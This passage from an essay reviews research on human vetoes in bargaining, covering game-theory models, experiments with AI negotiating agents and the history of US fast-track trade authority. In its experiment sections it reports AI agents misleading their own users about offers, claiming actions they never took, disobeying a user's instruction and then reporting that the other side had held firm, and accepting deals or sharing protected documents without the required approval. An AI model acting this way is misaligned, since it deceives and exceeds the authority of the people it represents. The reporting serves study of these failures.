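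A hidden veto can still protect the owner, since she can refuse a bad deal that the other side thought was final. But in many legal systems, an owner who lets her agent appear to have full authority can be bound by what it agrees to. She therefore has both a legal and a strategic reason to disclose the veto at the start.

Telling the other side about a human veto may lead to worse offers, because it usually means admitting that an AI is doing the bargaining. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players with a human label offered about 3.3 points to opponents with the same label and 2.4 to opponents with an AI label. When the experiment described the AI as acting on someone's behalf, the offers were 3.2 and 2.5, and the gap in earnings was about as large as before. Knowing that an AI acts for somebody differs from knowing that this person can refuse a deal, but the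 result suggests that merely mentioning a human won't improve offers much.

An experiment can avoid this effect by hiding the AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players could have an AI trade for them without the other players knowing, but they could not veto its decisions. This design isolates the quality of the offers, but it also means the experiment can't show whether a visible veto would have improved them.

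### What it costs to back down

The union officials in Schelling's example could still accept less than they had promised their members, but they would risk losing their jobs. Dutta (2024) builds a model around such penalties for conceding in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. Each round, two sides announce how much they want. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, each decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. The penalty for accepting grows the further a side retreats from its demand. If both stick to their demands, they lose a round and make new demands.

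In the simplest version, Side 1 pays *k*1 points for every point that it retreats, and Side 2 pays *k*2. Suppose also that the two know each other well enough to avoid needless delay. They then agree immediately on shares *z*1 and *z*2. If they are equally patient, those shares satisfy

*k*2 / (1 + *k*1) ≤ *z*2 / *z*1 ≤ (1 + *k*2) / *k*1

The following examples come from putting numbers into this formula:

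| Side 1's cost per point of retreat | Side 2's cost per point of retreat | Side 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 8–92% |
| 10 | 10 | 48–52% |
| 20 | 10 | 65–68% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1–10% |

The side that would lose more by backing down gets more, as Schelling expected. Neither side suffers these losses, because they agree before either has to back down. When both would lose little by backing down, almost any division is possible. This may be true of two AI agents with no reputation to lose.

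Dutta gives three ways that backing down from a demand can hurt a negotiator: voters may punish a politician for it, a contract may penalise a delegate for it, or the negotiator may lose face. An AI agent faces none of these unless its owner creates them, and the owner may not face them either. Someone who approves the sale price of a bicycle on her phone loses no face by accepting less than her agent demanded, because nobody is watching. A company that has publicly refused to pay more than a certain price may have more to lose, since its other suppliers would learn that its limit is negotiable.

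Patience matters in this model too. As the costs of retreat become very large, the ratio of Side 1's share to Side 2's approaches

(*k*1 / *k*2) × (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1)

where δ1 and δ2 are the two discount factors. Suppose that a human ratifier makes it twice as costly for Side 1 to back down as for Side 2. But she also takes so long to answer that Side 1 loses 10 percent of the deal's value each round, while Side 2 loses only 5 percent. The two effects cancel out, and the sides split the points evenly.

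The commitment in Dutta's model is also brief, because a side is penalized for retreating during a round but not for making a lower demand in the next one. Dutta's example is the dispute between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters in the 1980s. Canada's public claim to sovereignty at first left its negotiators little room to compromise, but they later sidestepped the issue, which amounted to retreating from the claim.

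### Making a veto believable

An owner who wants the other side to take her veto seriously could rely on a law, a published rule, a required signature or a record of past refusals. How well each would work for AI agents has to be inferred from the older cases.

A law that made certain deals invalid without a person's approval would be the easiest to check and the hardest for the owner to waive. The Senate's two-thirds rule has the same advantages. But a law can require a person's signature without making her read the deal, and it might also give the other side a veto.

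A company can publish a rule that its finance director must approve every contract above $10,000. Suppliers know that the company can make exceptions. They have more reason to believe that it will follow the rule if an exception would be expensive, for instance because other suppliers would hear about it and ask for the same treatment.

A required signature is more convincing if software enforces it. Some of the models Liu tested often ignored an instruction to ask first. When Liu added a code-based check to one model, it removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. A counterparty that can verify such a check knows that the agent can't close a deal alone, but still doesn't know whether the person who signs ever refuses.

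A record of refusals would help an agent show that its owner might reject a deal. Suppose that half of all owners approve every deal and the other half refuse one in five. If an owner approves ten deals in a row, the chance that she is in the first group rises from 50 to about 90 percent. A single refusal shows that she is in the second group.

An owner's record of approving and refusing deals can mislead. If her veto works, she has no bad deals to refuse, like Humphreys's ratifier, so after ten deals she seems to approve everything. She could also refuse a few unimportant deals to seem tough, or invent a record unless a marketplace or another outsider keeps it. Enforced signatures combined with an independent record seem the most promising choice for a company that makes many similar purchases, but a person selling one bicycle has no record to show.

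### Two vetoes and the cost of waiting

If both owners keep a veto, much of the advantage disappears, as it does when both negotiators have a legislature to satisfy. In Dutta's model, two equally patient sides split the points almost evenly if both face the same large penalty for backing down. Two vetoes also make a deal more likely to fail. If each owner approves 90 percent of the deals that reach her, and their decisions are independent, only 81 percent go through.

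The order of approval may also matter. Suppose the buyer approves at noon and the seller has until the evening. Unless the buyer can withdraw, only the seller can still refuse, and the seller can spend the afternoon looking for a better offer while holding the buyer's. The two could avoid this by making neither approval binding until both have arrived.

Even when only one side has a veto, the wait for its decision costs someone money. Suppose a supplier offers a part for $100 and holds the price overnight while the buyer's manager is asleep. By morning, the market price will be either $90 or $110, with equal probability. The manager will approve the deal if the market price is $110 and buy elsewhere if it is $90. On average, she pays $95, which is $5 less than the average market price, and the supplier earns $5 less than it would have by selling at the market price.

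The manager has gained from her veto even though the supplier never improved its offer. A supplier that understands this will charge for holding the price or let the offer expire before she wakes up. If the supplier can sell the part to someone else in the meantime, the manager bears the risk of the delay, and her veto works against her whenever she needs the part more than the supplier needs the sale.

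## Experiments with negotiators who answer to someone else

Psychologists studied people who bargain on behalf of others long before AI agents could do it. Pan and colleagues cite two of these studies, Klimoski and Ash's *Accountability and negotiator behavior* (1974) and Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's *Accountability to constituents: A two-edged sword* (1984), for the idea that the people a negotiator represents can change how she bargains. In the second, negotiators who had to account to constituents were more combative and reached poorer joint results if they did not expect to work with the other side again, but accountability improved joint results if they did.

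Accountability gives a negotiator less leverage than ratification does. A constituent who can only praise or blame the negotiator afterwards may change what the negotiator asks for, but the other side doesn't have to worry that the constituent will reject the deal. Experiments with AI agents have mostly measured how having a user affects the agent, rather than what the other side believes.

### A user who advises, answers and approves

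The experiment by Pan and colleagues comes closest to testing a human ratifier. It covered 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In half of them, neither side had a user, and both agents worked from written instructions. In the other half, one side had a user, played by the model GPT-5.6 Terra, who could advise the agent beforehand, answer its questions and refuse the deal. The same model bargained for both sides, so that, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 with a user faced Claude Haiku 4.5 without one.

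Having a user raised a side's payout by 13.7 percent on average. To put games with different stakes on one scale, the researchers divided each change by the highest average payout that either side earned. The results differed a great deal between games:

| Game | What the two sides settle | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | Price of an item that costs the seller 40 and is worth 90 to the buyer | +35.8% |
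| Ultimatum | Division of $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | An engineer's hourly rate and contract length | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | Price of a used bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | Price of a used car | +1.4% |
| CaSiNo | Division of food, water and firewood | +1.0% (no reliable effect) |
| Deal or No Deal | Division of books, hats and balls | −0.7% (no reliable effect) |

The figure for the car is small partly because of how it is scored. The seller's payout is the whole price, so 1.4 percent of a car worth about $12,000 is still around $170. The engineer and the manager have only $5 an hour between their limits, and their results vary widely, from a gain of 37.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a loss of 22.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

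Having a user to answer to helped in the first five games, where a better price for one side is a worse price for the other. It did not help in the two games with several kinds of item, where a good result also depends on finding swaps that suit both sides. Seven of the eight models gained between 9.6 and 19.0 percent on average. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 5, gained 1.7 percent, which could be chance.

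Agents with a user bargained harder than agents without one. On average, they opened with more extreme offers, conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35 percent of runs, compared with 2.92 percent for agents without a user. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the negotiations, and its labels for this tactic closely matched those one of the researchers assigned by hand in 20 negotiations.

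Claiming that one's hands are tied is Schelling's tactic, but here nothing backed up the claim, and making it had little relation to the payout. The correlation between the two was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.39 between the opening offer and the payout. The users' side seems to have gained mainly by asking for more at the start, and much less by claiming that its hands were tied.

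### Taking the approval step away

The user in these runs does several things at once, so Pan and colleagues also tried users who did less. A passive user gave the agent the facts about its costs or preferences in a fixed message, answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and always consented to the deal. With this user, payouts did not rise (−0.3 percent). When another user spoke freely before the talks and then behaved like the passive one, payouts rose by 7.0 percent.

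Both of these users would have approved any deal. The second still produced about half of the full gain, so that half must come from what the user said at the start.

The appendix goes further and removes the approval step while leaving the rest of the user's role in place. Pan and colleagues ran this version with only four of the models, for which the full gain was larger, at 24.0 percent:

| What the user does (four models) | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled its user |
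|---|---|---|
| Advises, answers questions and approves the deal | +24.0% | 13.4% |
| Advises and answers, but has no approval step | +22.5% | 4.3% |
| Advises at the start, then approves everything | +18.6% | 9.7% |
| Stays passive and approves everything | +0.9% | 8.5% |
| Does everything, and can read the agents' exchange | +22.2% | 13.9% |
| Does everything, and the agent has the user's private facts from the start | +24.2% | 15.8% |

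When the user had no power to refuse a deal, the user's side still gained 22.5 percent. The 1.5-point difference between having and lacking that power is about the size of the margin of error on either figure. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from talking to the user rather than from needing the user's consent.

This experiment gave the human veto little chance to work as leverage for the AI agent's side, so it is weak evidence that such a veto gives none. Nobody told the other side's agent that it faced a user, and its own instructions said that accepting an offer ends the negotiation immediately. It could learn about the user only from the notice of her decision, which came after it had made an offer and the user's agent had accepted it, so the veto could not have improved its first offer.

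The veto was also rather weak. The simulated users were told to compare a deal with no deal, which was worth nothing in most games, and not to refuse merely because the deal missed a target. Almost any deal passes that test, although a user with turns left could still hold out for a better one. Pan and colleagues do not report how often users refused. The agents were also told to seek their user's approval only when accepting the other side's offer. An offer that the agent itself makes appears to count as already authorised, so the user would have no vote if the other side accepted it.

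The experiment therefore shows that a hidden veto held by an easygoing user adds little leverage, as Schelling would have predicted. It did not test a veto that the other side knows about and has reason to fear.

The user probably helped by giving advice rather than information. The passive user gave its agent the relevant facts and gained nothing by it, while an agent that had those facts from the start gained as much as one that had to ask. In one published transcript, the user gives the agent a bargaining plan, telling it to open with a "strong but negotiable" proposal and which items to concede first. A side with a user also had two models working on its strategy, while the other side had one.

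If advice is what matters, the quality of the adviser should matter too, and there is some sign that it does. In the Ultimatum game, three agents gained an average of 24.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user and 10.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 5. In the bicycle sale, however, they gained 14.8 percent with Terra and 19.8 percent with Sonnet. Real people might give better or worse advice than either model, and would take longer.

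### What the ratifier hears before voting

Agents misled their own users in 14.3 percent of the main runs with a user, ranging from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Besides the misreporting described earlier, they claimed in 3.3 percent of these runs to have done something they had not. Agents also sent misleading messages to the other side more often when they had a user, in 5.5 percent of runs compared with 2.6 percent without one. Longer negotiations explain about a third of that increase.

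The approval step seems to be one reason agents mislead their users. When Pan and colleagues removed it, the share of runs in which the agent misled its user fell from 13.4 to 4.3 percent, presumably because the agent had one fewer report to make. Letting the user read the agents' exchange did not help, even though the user could then have checked the reports.

In two of the published transcripts, the outcome depended on what the ratifier saw. In the first, two agents were dividing books, hats and a ball. One agent told its user that the other side had offered both hats and the ball, when it had offered only the hats. The user said yes, but the software attached the actual terms to the request for final consent. The user noticed that the ball was missing and refused, although the agent blamed the discrepancy on the system.

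In the second transcript, the two sides were dividing $100, and both had users. The paying side's user told her agent to offer $42 and to accept the other side's demand for $43 only if the other side would not lower it. The agent promised to do so but accepted $43 without offering $42, then told her that the other side had "held firm". She approved the deal. The other user had told his own agent to settle for $41 if the push for $43 failed.

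Attaching the terms did not help the second user, because the terms she saw were already accurate. She lacked a true account of how the talks had gone. A ratifier needs that account to decide whether to hold out for a better offer, as the patient ratifier in Humphreys's model does, but not to compare the deal with having no deal.

### What a review would catch

Other experiments show violations that a person with a veto might prevent. Liu tested agents that had to ask before accepting offers in a middle range, such as $2,650 to $3,600 to settle a $5,450 hospital bill. In 2 to 23 percent of negotiations, depending on the model, the agents accepted a deal without the required approval or shared a protected document without permission.

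Having the owner approve the final deal has an advantage over giving the agent instructions at the beginning, because owners change their minds. In 30 percent of Liu's situations, the owner tightened the limit after the third turn. Agents still reached agreements after such a change, but 13 percent of those agreements met the old limit and not the new one. An owner who had to approve the final deal could have caught all of these.

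After Liu added the code-based check to one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell slightly, from 59 to 54 percent, while the average share of the possible gain rose from 13 to 16 percent. Agreements worse than the owner's limit disappeared. The check therefore protected the owner better, but the experiment could not have detected leverage, because Liu's counterparty follows a script with no rule for a human veto. The script reacts only to evidence, complaints to a supervisor and what the agent reveals.

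One of the tests does use Schelling's argument against the agents. The counterparty falsely claims that a law or company policy prevents it from offering more, but otherwise concedes at its usual pace. The agents reached the right outcome without breaching a duty to the owner about 38 percent of the time, about the same as with a cooperative counterparty. An unsupported claim of limited authority therefore did not lower their success rate, though this measure is too coarse to show whether they settled for slightly worse prices. The result is consistent with the experiment by Pan and colleagues, where such claims had weak effects.

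*When LLM Agents Negotiate* deliberately left out human sign-off, so its failures roughly show which contracts a reviewer would have had to stop. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity of goods and a payment, with instructions to reject any contract on which they expected to lose money. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, the middle group did so in 0.6 percent, and the strongest never did. Two older models that do not reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for most of the failures. They accepted such contracts in 36.2 percent and 20.0 percent of their negotiations, respectively.

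In 109 of the 138 bad contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods. A short program can catch this mistake, and newer models hardly ever make it, so preventing it is now a poor reason to keep a human veto. A better reason is that a person may know something the agent doesn't, like the Project Deal participant who already owned the snowboard.

The same study also bears on leverage. Each agent was told both sides' discount factors, which measure patience. When the buyer's was 0.9 and the seller's 0.4, the buyer took 70.9 percent of the gain on average, compared with about 91 percent in theory. When the factors were reversed, the buyer took 40.2 percent, compared with about 13 percent in theory.

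Agents therefore respond to announced patience, although less than theory predicts. If a patient human had to approve the deal and the other side's agent knew it, the offers might improve as Humphreys describes. But these two settings differ in both sides' patience, so comparing them cannot show whether an agent conceded because of its own impatience or the other side's patience. The announced figures were also true by design, while a real counterparty would have to decide whether to believe them.

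### Are people tougher than their agents?

A ratifier who would accept anything her agent accepts adds no leverage, so it matters whether people are harder to please than AI models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in a game where three players trade coloured chips. Each player privately values the colours differently, so trades can benefit both parties. The researchers had 216 people play and then gave the same starting positions to groups of AI models.

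In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the greatest possible gain and AI models up to 62 percent. GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that left much of the gain to the other players, and the other copies of GPT-4o accepted most of them. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often. A program written specifically for this game made self-interested offers that the others often rejected, but it still earned the most, between 74 and 80 percent of the maximum.

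A person reviewing GPT-4o's trades would therefore probably have rejected some that it accepted, and a ratifier matters only if such disagreements occur. This is an inference, because people in the experiment traded only with people, and models only with copies of themselves. The gap between people and models may also have narrowed since GPT-4o's release in 2024, as the newer agents in the experiment by Pan and colleagues made several offers before settling.

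*Choose Your Agent* did let people review an AI's decisions in the same chip game. Its 243 participants played one round with each of three kinds of help. An "Advisor" drafted each offer or reply, which the player could change or discard. A "Coach" commented on the player's own draft. A "Delegate" acted alone, and the player had no veto.

When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44 percent of players picked the Advisor, which left them a veto, and 19 percent picked the Delegate. But only the groups with access to the Delegate seemed to do better than earlier groups without AI. The earlier groups achieved about 54 percent of the maximum gain. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more, and those with the Advisor 0.6 points more. The Delegate's advantage is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for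 testing several kinds of help.

Players rewrote 29 percent of the offers they had asked the Advisor to draft, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. They had 60 seconds for each offer and spent about ten waiting for the AI, so some of the poor editing may reflect haste. Giving people a veto seems to have left some value unclaimed. The result is weak evidence about whether a veto can get one side a larger share, because players used theirs before an offer went out, without the others knowing.

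The paper suggests, but did not test, a compromise in which the AI's decision takes effect unless the person objects within a set time. It warns that the benefit would shrink if people felt they had to check everything. The compromise also gives the person less leverage than requiring her explicit approval, because a deal goes through rather than fails if she does nothing, and a counterparty can hope she is too busy to object.

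### An experiment on the veto itself

In none of these experiments did researchers tell a counterparty that a person may refuse the deal and then compare its offers with the ones it would otherwise have made. That comparison would not be difficult to run. Researchers would need to vary separately whether the user can refuse, whether the counterparty knows this, and how willing the user is to refuse.

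A good first experiment would use the Buy-Sell game, in which the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 90 to the buyer, so an even split is a price of 65. Suppose an agent negotiates the sale for a user who must approve the price. A lenient user approves any price above 40, and a demanding one refuses anything below 75. To keep the user's advice from affecting the result, the agent gets the same written instructions every time and cannot consult the user during the talks.

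| Condition | Can the user refuse? | What the buyer's agent hears | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Nothing about a user | – |
| 2 | Yes | Nothing about a user | Lenient |
| 3 | Yes | Nothing about a user | Demanding |
| 4 | Yes | A user must approve | Lenient |
| 5 | Yes | A user must approve | Demanding |
| 6 | Yes | A user must approve, and has often refused | Demanding |
| 7 | No | A user must approve (untrue) | – |

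Conditions 3 and 5 have the same user with the same power and differ only in what the buyer's agent knows. If the agent's first offers are higher in condition 5, the announcement has produced leverage. Condition 6 adds a record of refusals, and comparing it with condition 5 would show whether the buyer's agent needs a reason to believe that the user is serious. If Schelling is right, the buyer's offers should move towards 75 in condition 6.

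The buyer's agent is told the same thing in conditions 4, 5 and 7, so its first offers should be the same in all three, apart from chance. Differences should appear only after the demanding user has refused something. If the false claim in condition 7 works as well as a real veto to the end of the negotiation, a real veto is unnecessary for leverage, at least until counterparties learn to check such claims.

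As with treaties and loans, the averages would have to include the failed talks. A buyer who knows nothing about the demanding user may keep offering 65 until time runs out, leaving both sides with nothing.

Measuring how much the veto protects the user requires one more change. In the ordinary game, a seller without a deal gets nothing, so refusing 65 doesn't protect her from a loss. In some runs she should therefore have another buyer who will pay 75. Refusing offers below 75 would then save her money, and the researchers could add up how much. Only the user should know about this buyer, because an agent that knew would hold out for 75 by itself, and the user's veto would add no protection.

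In some runs, the buyer should also be able to buy elsewhere, because a real buyer who hears about a demanding ratifier might prefer an easier seller. The buyer should know in every condition that it is dealing with an AI agent, because otherwise the announcement of a human user would also reveal that the seller is an AI.

Testing seven conditions in the five games where a user made a difference, with eight models and 100 runs of each combination, takes 28,000 negotiations, two and a half times as many as the main comparison by Pan and colleagues. Repeating part of the experiment with people as the buyers would cost much more per negotiation, but people may take a stranger's right to refuse more seriously than models do, or resent it more.

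## How trading partners have responded to legislatures that must approve

In the earlier 100-point example, a counterparty that knows only that the ratifier's minimum is between 40 and 80 gets 22.5 points on average. It would get 50 without a ratifier, so it would gain 27.5 points by getting the other side to drop the approval requirement.

Most of that loss, however, comes from the counterparty having to guess the minimum. If it could learn the minimum before making its offer, it would offer exactly that and keep 40 points on average, and no deal would fail. The constrained side would also do better, averaging 60 points instead of 52.5. The counterparty can therefore recover 17.5 of the 27.5 points it loses to the veto while the veto stays in place. Foreign governments have negotiated for decades with the United States, whose legislature may refuse a deal, and they have mostly asked for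 more certainty without trying to remove the veto.

### A customs rule that Congress would not repeal

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs and regulate foreign trade, but the president negotiates with other countries. In 1962 Congress authorised the president to cut tariffs for five years, and American negotiators used this authority in the Kennedy Round, the world trade talks of 1963 to 1967. They also promised changes beyond tariffs, including the abolition of the American Selling Price, a rule under which the United States taxed certain imports, mainly chemicals, on the price of the competing American product. If a foreign dye cost $1 and the American version cost $2, a 40 percent duty came to 80 cents instead of 40 cents.

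Congress had objected in advance, passing a resolution in 1966 that told the Johnson administration not to make commitments of this kind (Fergusson, 2015, *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy*). Johnson ignored it, and Congress declined to change the law. European governments had prepared for a refusal by splitting the chemicals deal in two and making some of their own tariff cuts conditional on repeal. When the repeal failed, they kept those tariffs.

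That was an easy way to deal with a legislature that might not ratify, but it works only if the parties can separate what the legislature might reject from the rest of the deal. Later trade talks were increasingly about rules and regulations, nearly all of which required a change in American law.

The president's authority to cut tariffs expired in 1967, and Congress did not replace it until the Trade Act of 1974, which created what became known as fast-track authority. In its report on the bill, which Fergusson quotes, the Senate Finance Committee wrote that trading partners had "expressed an unwillingness to negotiate without some assurances" that Congress would consider an agreement within a definite time. This is fairly direct evidence that trading partners pressed for a change in the ratification procedure, although it comes from a committee that was recommending the change.

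Under fast track, the president has to consult Congress during the talks and pursue objectives that Congress sets. In return, Congress promises to vote on the finished agreement without amending it. Each chamber may debate the bill for at most 20 hours, and Congress has to finish within 90 legislative days (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi 2007, *Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations*). The first big package under these rules, which abolished the American Selling Price, passed in 1979 by 395 to 7 in the House and 90 to 4 in the Senate.

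Congress kept its power to refuse a deal. Its partners cared so much about amendments because they let Congress treat a foreign government's final offer as an opening bid. Suppose the negotiators agree on 50 points for each side, and Congress would accept anything above 45. If Congress can only vote yes or no, it votes yes. If it can amend, it can raise its own side's share to 60 and send the text back. The foreign government may accept the change because it may already have announced the deal and made enemies at home over it.

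A legislature that can amend a trade agreement is in effect a second negotiator, who can change the text after the first has agreed to it. Taking away its power to amend shifts power to those who write the text, including the foreign government, just as voters who can only accept or reject a budget lose power to the school superintendent in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

### Waiting for Congress in the Pacific talks

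Japan and Canada used the same argument forty years later, in talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. Congress had let fast track, by then called trade promotion authority, expire in 2007. Japan had some of the world's highest barriers to farm imports, and its prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had promised to protect rice, sugar, wheat, dairy, beef, and pork.

The Center for Global Development's *Chickens, Eggs, and the Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2014) draws on a week of meetings in Tokyo with officials and others who were following the talks. The Japanese worried that the American negotiator, Michael Froman, might accept a concession and then ask for more, or might be unable to deliver what he promised in return. Froman was refusing to make any concessions, possibly because they could cost him votes in Congress to renew trade promotion authority. The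 Obama administration seemed to want a finished agreement first, to show Congress why the authority was needed, while its partners wanted the authority in place before they would finish.

By April 2015 Canada and Japan were insisting that the US have trade promotion authority (TPA) in place before they would close the deal, according to Reuters' *U.S. failure to fast track trade deal authority bill annoys negotiators* (2015). A source from one of the negotiating countries summed up their message as "get the TPA and we'll close the next day". New Zealand's trade minister, Tim Groser, said he did not know whether this was a genuine argument or a "facade".

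Groser's doubt is reasonable. A government that will soon disappoint its farmers has good reason to blame the delay on another country's legislature, and Japan and the United States had still not settled their dispute over farm goods and cars. Congress renewed the authority in June 2015, but the twelve countries did not finish until October, which suggests that possible amendments were one of several obstacles.

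Although they held back their last concessions, the partners had also negotiated for about five years without the authority, presumably because they expected Congress to renew it in time.

Fast track kept Congress from amending the Trans-Pacific Partnership, but it didn't require the president to submit the agreement for a vote. Congress never voted on it, and President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017.

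### Why a partner might refuse even to start

Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2020), in *Fast-Track Authority*, argue that a smaller country may be right to refuse talks unless Congress first gives up its power to amend the agreement, as it does under fast track. They quote Hermann von Bertrab, Mexico's chief negotiator for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), who wrote that without fast track, foreign countries would "hesitate even to begin the process of negotiations".

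Their explanation is a hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment that is worth little outside the relationship and the other then demands better terms. While governments are still negotiating, Mexican firms prepare for the American market by improving quality, redesigning packaging and looking for distributors. Much of what they spend is lost if the agreement falls through.

Suppose Mexico's welfare is 100 if it never negotiates, 104 if the agreement goes ahead as written, and 94 if its firms invest and the agreement then collapses. Once the firms have invested, Congress can amend the agreement until Mexico gets only 95, and Mexico will accept because refusing would leave it with 94. A Mexican government that sees this coming will not start talks, because 95 is less than the 100 it already has.

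If Congress can only approve or reject, Mexico no longer has to fear the 95. A rejection would still leave it with 94, but in the model Congress and the president want the same things, so Congress has no reason to reject the deal the president negotiated.

In the model, the amendments concern rules of origin, which decide whether a product counts as made inside the free-trade area. Importers pay the ordinary tariff on products that don't qualify. Celik and colleagues chose these rules because members of a free-trade area have to abolish tariffs among themselves but can still write rules of origin so strict that few goods qualify. The model measures a deal's strictness by the share of industries whose goods are still subject to the tariff. The president makes Mexico a take-it-or-leave-it offer, setting that share as high as he can without making Mexico worse off than if it had never negotiated.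 Once Mexican firms have invested, Mexico has more to lose by walking away, so Congress could raise the share further.

Mexico therefore ends up with what it would have had without talks, and the United States takes the whole gain. Fast track saves Mexico from a loss, but the United States profits from the promise, because without it there would be no agreement. If Mexico had some bargaining power, the hold-up problem would be milder.

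The result can disappear when exporters and their suppliers depend heavily on each other. In that case, firms preparing to export create demand for a wider range of local parts, which lowers costs across the economy. Mexico may be no worse off for having invested even if the agreement fails, so Congress has nothing to exploit. Celik and colleagues think this may help explain the unusual cases in which a country negotiated without fast track. They know of only two agreements that never had fast track, the 1965 car pact with Canada and the free-trade agreement with Jordan.

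One objection is that Congress could repeal its promise just before the vote. Celik and colleagues reply that the president would have to sign the repeal and that it would badly damage Congress's reputation. But they assume that Congress and the president agree, while the Schelling conjecture depends on the two disagreeing. Their model gives a partner good reason to fear amendments, but it cannot show how much the partner should fear a refusal to ratify.

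### Why legislators give up their amendments

In Conconi and colleagues' account, some legislators represent districts whose main industries compete with imports, some represent exporting districts, and the rest represent districts with a mix of industries like the country's. The president represents the whole country. Without fast track, Congress will rewrite anything its majority dislikes, so the foreign government is in effect bargaining with that majority. With fast track, the foreign government bargains with the president.

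A protectionist majority cares less about reaching an agreement, so it drives a harder bargain. Conconi and colleagues find that, unless exporting districts have a majority, agreements negotiated without fast track are more favourable to the United States, and that foreign governments therefore prefer to negotiate under fast track. They cite Schelling for the idea that a principal can gain by sending someone less eager for a deal.

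This makes the vote on fast track a choice of negotiator. When protectionists have the majority, they have no reason to hand the job to a president who is keener on trade than they are. A legislator from a mixed district might get a better deal by sending the protectionists, but if they are too protectionist, the country will give up trade that would have benefited her district, and she does better to send the president.

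Conconi and colleagues tested this theory on the thirteen House and Senate votes on fast track between 1973 and 2002. Representatives were less likely to vote yes when more of their district's jobs were in industries that compete with imports. This fits the theory, but it would also be expected if legislators simply voted against trade deals that threatened local jobs. The theory also predicts that legislators from mixed districts will be less willing to grant fast track when there are more of them, because their coalition with protectionists would then be more moderate. The votes fit this prediction too, and that pattern is harder to explain by local jobs alone.

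Congress might also want fast track for domestic reasons. *When Is It Optimal to Delegate* (Celik, Karabay and McLaren, 2015) models legislators who use it to stop themselves from competing for protection for their own districts, because that competition leaves most of them worse off. If this is the main reason, Congress would have given up its power to amend trade agreements even if no foreign government had asked. Both explanations can be true, which makes it harder to say how much of the change was due to pressure from abroad.

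Foreign governments also continued some dealings with the United States when fast track lapsed. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of fast track, points out that Congress delegated none of its trade powers in 1967–75 or 1995–2002, and that trade grew and agreements multiplied anyway.

### Did giving up amendments increase American leverage?

Fergusson's report, written for Congress's research service, describes fast track as giving the president "added leverage". Erskine Bowles, the White House chief of staff in 1997, said it would give the president "the credibility to negotiate tough trade deals". It is odd for American officials to say this if amendments get the United States better terms. Their claims also conflict with Schelling's theory, in which a president with a difficult Congress behind him should be better off.

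Part of the answer is that these people were looking at different numbers, either what the United States gets from a completed deal or what it averages across all deals, including those that fail. Suppose a partner expects Congress to demand another 10 points, so it offers the American negotiators only 45. The United States gets 55 if the deal survives the amendments, but only half of such deals do, so it averages 27.5, counting a failed deal as zero. Under fast track, the partner offers 50 at the start and nine in ten deals go through, so the United States averages 45.

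| | Offer to the negotiators | Final terms if the deal passes | Share of deals that pass | Average for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress can amend | 45 | 55 | 50% | 27.5 |
| Congress can only approve or refuse | 50 | 50 | 90% | 45 |

With these invented figures, an American negotiator sees the offer rise from 45 to 50 and calls that leverage. Anyone who compares signed agreements sees the American share fall from 55 to 50 and concludes that the United States has lost leverage. Both are right, and the average depends mostly on how many deals fail. Congress would do better to keep the amendments if nine in ten deals survived them.

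The officials also had an interest in the answer, since Bowles was asking Congress for fast-track authority at the time. Fergusson is more careful. He writes at one point that fast track "presumably" adds leverage, and he notes in a footnote that three agreements waited more than three years for Congress to act.

The US trade agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea show that a legislature can win concessions even when it can only approve or reject a deal. The United States signed all three before fast track expired in 2007, so Congress could not amend them. But Democrats in Congress disliked them, and no vote took place. In 2010 the Obama administration reopened talks with South Korea, which agreed to let the United States keep its tariff on imported cars for several years longer. Congress approved all three agreements in October 2011.

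South Korea improved its offer on cars because the agreement would otherwise have stalled. It received some smaller concessions in return, including more time to remove its tariff on American pork. Still, this looks like the leverage that Schelling described, and it happened under fast track, which bars Congress from amending an agreement. That rule offered South Korea little protection, because the president could change the agreement himself before submitting it.

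### Wallonia, and deals drafted around national parliaments

Europe's difficulty is that so many parliaments may have to approve a trade agreement. If the agreement covers matters partly under the member countries' control, every national parliament must approve it, and Belgium's regional parliaments have a say too. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, refused to let Belgium sign the European Union's trade agreement with Canada. The EU needed Belgium's signature, so it could not sign either. Canada's trade minister, Chrystia Freeland, walked out of talks with the Walloon government, saying that the EU seemed incapable of reaching an agreement.

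Belgium signed two weeks later, with the text of the agreement unchanged. Canada and the EU attached a statement on how to interpret it, confirming among other things that governments could still regulate in the public interest. Belgium promised to ask the EU's highest court whether the planned tribunal for disputes with foreign investors was lawful, and Wallonia kept the right to refuse final ratification. The court approved the tribunal in 2019.

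Wallonia obtained a good deal of protection and some reassurance, but Canada gave up very little. That is a modest result for a region that could block an agreement covering half a billion people. This may be partly because Wallonia objected late, after Canada had spent seven years negotiating and did not want to reopen the text. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, before all the national parliaments have approved it.

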